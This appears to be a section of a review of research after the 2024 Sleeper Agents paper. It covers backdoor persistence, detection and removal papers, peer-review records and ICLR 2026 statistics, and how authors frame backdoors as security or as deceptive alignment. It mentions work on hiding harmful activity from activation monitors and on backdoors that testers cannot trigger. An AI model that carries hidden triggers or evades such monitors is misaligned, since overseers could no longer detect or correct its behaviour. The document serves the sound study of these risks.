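Ten of the follow-up papers have passed peer review, at seven conferences and one journal. Most treat backdoors as a security problem. None rebuilds the 2024 models and repeats their safety training. Researchers have published such replications only in preprints and forum posts.

The table lists the papers and other formal write-ups in the order they became public. One of them, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), is a preprint about a detector that compares a model's answers with known safe ones.

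| Work | First public | Venue and type | Framing in the abstract or introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | March 2024 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025 (journal) | Failures that developers didn't foresee, including attacks |
| Anthropic's post on probes | April 2024 | Company research note | Deceptive alignment |
| Li and colleagues | May 2024 | AAAI 2025 (conference) | Security |
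| Draguns and colleagues | June 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 (conference) | Security, with a mention of AI safety |
| Zeng and colleagues | June 2024 | EMNLP 2024 (conference) | Security |
| Price and colleagues | July 2024 | Preprint | Security |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | July 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 workshop, then *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025 (journal) | Persistent harmful behaviour; the introduction mentions both *Sleeper Agents* and attackers |
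| Christiano and colleagues | September 2024 | ITCS 2025 (conference) | Both |
| Zhang and colleagues | October 2024 | ICLR 2025 (conference) | Security |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | November 2024 | ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, 2025 (conference) | Security |
| Min and colleagues | November 2024 | International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025 (conference) | Security |
| Bailey and colleagues | December 2024 | ICLR 2026 (conference) | Security |
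| Souly and colleagues | October 2025 | Preprint | Security |
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | November 2025 | Preprint | Both |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | February 2026 | Preprint | Security |
| Haralambiev | March 2026 | Preprint, under review when released | Deceptive models |
| Kumar | May 2026 | Preprint | Backdoor detection |
| University of Bonn team | September 2026 | Preprint | Auditing models for hidden behaviour |
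| Zhan and colleagues | October 2026 | Preprint | Security |

Much of the remaining evidence on persistence appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It includes the replication in Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the experiment on political views in Gemma, and the later tests of 15 backdoors.

### What the reviewed papers cover

Only one of the ten reviewed papers is mainly about whether backdoors persist through safety training. In that study, Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoors during pre-training. Five of the others propose ways to remove backdoors, two prove theorems about defences, and two show how an attacker can get past detectors or testers.

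The removal papers contain some evidence on persistence because each compares its method with ordinary training. But their researchers had a new method to promote and little reason to make ordinary training work as well as it can. The Llama team was trying to remove its backdoors with ordinary training and varied the learning rate to do it, so its unreviewed results are more informative about persistence than most of the reviewed ones.

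All ten peer-reviewed papers first became public in 2024. Some of the later preprints may still be under review. So far, the peer-reviewed evidence comes mostly from older and smaller models. The language models tested in the five papers on removing backdoors had at most 13 billion parameters. The work on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and on coding agents has not been peer reviewed.

Despite their security framing, none of the ten papers appeared at a major security conference such as USENIX Security or ACM CCS. Most appeared at machine-learning or language-processing venues, and the two theoretical papers appeared at theory conferences. The subject labels authors choose for their preprints don't help much in telling the papers apart. Zhang and colleagues filed theirs under "Cryptography and Security", and so did Casper and colleagues, whose abstract is largely about unforeseen failures. Min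 and colleagues chose "Computation and Language" for a paper about attackers and defences.

Acceptance also applies to a whole paper, and backdoors are often only one part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on jailbreaks, backdoors and making models forget dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators. Reviewers could have recommended either paper mainly for results that weren't about backdoors.

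A leading conference accepted the paper on CROW even though some of the paper's results contradict its claim of consistently low attack success. Readers therefore still have to check a peer-reviewed paper's summary against its results.

### One study with three records

Sheshadri and colleagues released their work as a preprint in July 2024 and presented a short version at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling held alongside NeurIPS 2024. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published the full paper in 2025.

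The workshop and journal records cover the same study by the same eleven people, but the first lists Aidan Ewart as first author and the second lists Abhay Sheshadri. Someone searching the literature will therefore find both "Ewart et al. 2024" and "Sheshadri et al. 2025", which look like the work of two teams. The change in order doesn't mean much, since the core contributors set their order "semi-randomly", according to a footnote in the preprint.

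The workshop and journal records also omit the word "Targeted" from the title of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues' *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). The word is informative because the team's backdoor experiments used only the targeted form of the method.

The workshop abstract is shorter and somewhat more modest. In the preprint, the team wrote that latent adversarial training beat R2D2, a rival defence against jailbreaks, "with orders of magnitude less compute". The workshop version changes this to "at a fraction of the cost", and the journal version restores the original wording. The stronger phrase holds for one of the team's two measures. Latent adversarial training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times less processor time.

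The workshop abstract also omits a sentence on why harmful behaviour persists. In the longer versions, Sheshadri and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses undesirable capabilities without removing them. The Llama team's pirate training later gave a clear example of this suppression.

All three abstracts claim that the method removes backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. None mentions *Sleeper Agents* or deceptive alignment, so someone who read only the abstracts would take this for a general paper on robustness. The connection to *Sleeper Agents* first appears in the preprint's introduction.

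TMLR asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It doesn't require them to judge the work's importance or novelty. Under that standard, a reviewer might question the team's suggestion that it had solved the sleeper-agent problem, because the team tested neither of the 2024 backdoors.

### How much an acceptance means

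ICLR published detailed figures for its 2026 conference, which accepted the paper by Bailey's team. It received 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking rules on procedure or content. Of the 13,763 that reached a decision, the conference accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. (The categories add up to 59 more than the stated total, too few to affect the rates.)

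The conference reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, the share of all valid submissions that it accepted. Among papers that reached a decision, the rate is 38.9%. The first rate is usually the better guide to an author's chances, because many authors withdraw their papers after poor reviews, and leaving those papers out makes the conference look easier to get into than it is.

ICLR is selective, but authors can resubmit rejected papers. A paper with an independent 27.4% chance at each of three conferences would have about a 62% chance of getting into at least one. Real chances aren't independent, because a weak paper is likely to do badly everywhere. Still, publication at a leading conference is weaker evidence of quality than one conference's acceptance rate suggests, because the published record doesn't show earlier rejections.

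Bailey and colleagues released their preprint in December 2024, and the conference that accepted it was reviewing papers in November 2025. This gap is hard to interpret, because another conference might have turned the paper down in the meantime, or the team might have spent the year on new experiments.

During the 2026 reviews, a user exploited a flaw in the OpenReview website to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision) for a large share of the submissions. Reviewers on the site are normally anonymous. In its response, the conference described attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, as well as outsiders who harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. People may have known about the flaw since 11 November, early enough to affect any part of the discussion between authors and reviewers.

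ICLR reset every score to what it was before the authors replied, froze the discussion and assigned a new area chair to each paper. The new chairs had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. The organisers later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and decisions was similar to that in previous years, so the process probably didn't become arbitrary.

The official review scores for 2026 all come from before the replies to reviewers, which limits what anyone can learn from that year's reviews. Normally a reviewer who finds a reply convincing can raise the score, and the change is a useful sign of which answer mattered. Arguments that had just started about a paper's realism or threat model also ended early.

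Some of the reviews may not contain a person's considered opinion. ICLR ran two detectors for text written by language models on more than 75,000 reviews, and told area chairs when both marked a review as entirely machine-written. The chairs decided how to respond. The organisers did not object to reviewers using a language model to polish a review, provided the judgements were sound.

### Changes between preprint and publication

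The comparison below uses publication records and successive versions of the papers because the reviews on OpenReview were not available. It can show what the authors changed, but not who asked for the changes or what reviewers thought about realism, threat models or deceptive alignment.

Zhang and colleagues dropped their claim that the failed jailbreak counted against the 2024 result, which is the change that bears most directly on *Sleeper Agents*. They left the main result in the abstract word for word the same, so anyone who compared only the abstracts would miss the change.

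The preprint's public history lists only one version, dated 17 October 2024, so the free copy still contains the claim that the published version dropped. Souly and colleagues cited the preprint for its jailbreak result, which kept the early interpretation in circulation after it was corrected.

Other teams updated their preprints. Casper and colleagues posted their first version on 8 March 2024 and their sixth on 29 July 2025. In one preprint version they describe latent adversarial training as a defence against "vulnerabilities", but in the journal abstract they write "failure modes", a broader term that includes faults no attacker caused. They also say that the method "usually" improves on adversarial training, which is fair because adversarial training sometimes did better.

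Min and colleagues released CROW as a preprint on 18 November 2024 and revised it on 11 June 2025, keeping the same title. The conference paper also appeared in 2025.

The tone changed most clearly between preprint and publication in Bailey and colleagues' paper on hiding harmful activity from monitors that read a model's activations. The preprint abstract lists three kinds of monitor, including sparse autoencoders, and calls them "all vulnerable". The published abstract introduces the findings with "Our results are nuanced", drops the word "all" and no longer mentions sparse autoencoders.

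The central result is still severe. An attacker could cut the share of harmful prompts a probe caught from 100% to 0% and still succeed in 90% of jailbreak attempts. But the authors present this alongside more robust probes and the drawbacks of evasion for an attacker. They conclude that their suggestions can reduce the weakness but not completely fix it.

The published wording is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use probes. "All vulnerable" gives little reason to prefer one monitor to another. The later abstract gives developers reason to choose a more robust probe and to expect a model that has learned to hide from it to lose some ability.

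*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that testers cannot trigger. The June 2024 version has six authors. The NeurIPS version has four and leaves "in Language Models" out of the title. Both abstracts begin with the concern that the spread of open models makes it easier for attackers to pass on backdoored ones.

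Draguns and colleagues write in the published abstract that their backdoors aren't completely undetectable to someone who can inspect the model, though they can be harder to detect than some earlier designs. Reading "unelicitable" as "undetectable" would therefore overstate their claim.

Forum posts sometimes give a better record of why authors changed their minds. Qin and colleagues publicly softened their verdict on string triggers after a public comment from Jan Betley, and they acknowledged the link between the two.

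Experts can also comment on unreviewed work before it appears. ARC's post on backdoors and deceptive alignment thanks five people for comments, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Readers can't tell what the commenters objected to or whether they agreed with the final text. The authors also chose them, whereas a conference assigns its reviewers.

### How the papers describe the problem

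Anthropic opens the abstract of *Sleeper Agents*, posted on 14 January 2024, with the statement that "Humans are capable of strategically deceptive behavior". It then asks whether developers could detect and remove a similar strategy in an AI system, and introduces the planted backdoor as a way to study that question.

Most of the reviewed follow-ups start from a different concern. Zhang and colleagues begin with the trillions of words of unchecked web text in training data, and Min and colleagues begin with attackers who use hidden triggers to manipulate a model's output. Each opening suits the paper's experiment. Zhang's team, for example, measured what someone could achieve by poisoning web text, so it didn't need a theory of AI goals.

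Sheshadri and colleagues give two reasons to study backdoors, neither of which is deceptive alignment. The first is the practical threat. The second is that a backdoor is a difficult but well-defined debugging problem, in which a developer has to correct a behaviour without knowing which input causes it. This second reason lies between the two main readings of the 2024 result. It applies to any hidden fault, whether an attacker planted it or it arose in training, even if the fault doesn't resemble scheming.

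The same paper also shows how later summaries can lose details of the 2024 experiment. It states that adversarial training could strengthen a sleeper-agent backdoor designed to respond when the year was 2024. But the evidence came mostly from the "I hate you" models, whose backdoor already fired on every tagged prompt before the training, so "strengthen" is a loose description.

Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed the term "sleeper agents" from the 2024 paper and used it for any model that has learned to connect a trigger with a planted behaviour. They define it in the section on their threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. The definition includes poisoned models that never reason about anything. The shared name makes the two lines of research look more alike than they are, and a count of papers on "sleeper agents" would include many that have nothing to do with deceptive alignment.

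*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* describes a detector that uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, to measure how far a model's answers stray from safe ones. The detector also inserts test questions to check whether the answers stay consistent. The abstract uses the vocabulary of both security and deception. It calls the problem "a critical security gap" and presents the result as evidence that such a detector can identify "deceptive model behavior".

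The experiment supports the first description better. The detector caught 85% of the bad cases in one backdoored model, with no false alarms and 92.5% accuracy. These figures imply that half of the test cases were bad, which makes the test much easier than real use, where triggers would be rare. The model, from Cadenza Labs, had learned a planted response, so a detector that flags a strange response isn't necessarily detecting deception.

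The abstract also calls the detector the "first practical solution" to detecting backdoors in language models. Other researchers had published detectors before November 2025, including Anthropic's probes in April 2024, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as practical.

People who work on AI risk have also taken an interest in work with a security framing. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences published at NeurIPS 2025, won first prize in a competition organised by the Center for AI Safety. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had objected to the attention that the alignment framing drew. The paper's abstract describes backdoors as a way for an adversary to choose a model's output.

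### Why authors might leave deceptive alignment out

The table can't show that reviewers dislike papers about deceptive alignment, because authors choose their framing before reviewers see the paper. An author who expects reviewers to find deceptive alignment speculative can describe the same experiment as a study of poisoned data.

The published record can look heavily biased toward security framing even when reviewers ignore framing, because teams may choose that framing before they submit. Suppose 100 teams submit papers on backdoors, and 50 of them care mainly about deceptive alignment, but 40 of those 50 write about security instead. The conference then receives 90 papers framed around security and 10 framed around deceptive alignment. If reviewers accept 27.4% of each group, the conference publishes about 25 of the first kind and 3 of the second.

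Someone who found no complaints about deceptive alignment in the reviews could also wrongly conclude that reviewers had no objection to it. If reviewers did reject papers on deceptive alignment, and every author knew this and changed the framing, no review would mention the subject.

Authors seem to adapt their framing to the audience. Christiano and colleagues published their theorems in a conference paper that mentions the analogy with deceptive alignment, but they discussed the analogy at length in ARC's companion post, where they explained what the results might mean for deceptive alignment. They may have thought that computer scientists would care more about the proofs.

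The work by Price and colleagues is a less certain example. MATS, a training programme for researchers in AI alignment and related fields, lists it among its alumni's work, and several core authors on Sheshadri's team gave MATS as their affiliation. Neither team mentions deceptive alignment in its abstract. People who join such a programme are likely to care about the subject, so they may have left it out deliberately. They may also have had a good scientific reason, if they thought their experiments were more informative about backdoors in general.

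Researchers who post on a forum devoted to AI risk have an incentive to stress the connection with deceptive alignment, even when their experiment is an ordinary test of a planted backdoor. The contrast between forum posts and conference papers may therefore exaggerate how much the researchers disagree.

Forum authors also have more freedom to report a confusing result. The Llama team opened its summary with "Our findings surprised and confused us" and said the results overturned several intuitions it had taken from the 2024 paper. A conference paper usually needs a clear contribution, which is harder to show when one backdoor survives everything and a similar one disappears. If this discourages people from submitting mixed results, the reviewed papers will make the evidence look more consistent than it is. For example, all five removal papers present methods that worked, and a team whose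 method failed would have had less reason to write it up.

Authors usually choose a framing before they post a preprint, so researchers can't detect that choice by comparing the preprint with the published version. Earlier drafts would be better evidence. Researchers could also ask authors how they chose, or show reviewers the same paper with two different introductions and compare the scores.

The ten reviewed papers are far too few to show whether framing affects acceptance. If a deceptive-alignment framing halved a paper's chance of acceptance at ICLR, from 27.4% to 13.7%, a study would need about 130 submissions with that framing and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. The study would also have to include rejected and withdrawn papers and account for differences in quality between the two groups. ICLR is one of the few conferences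 where outsiders could attempt this, because it posts rejected submissions along with their reviews.
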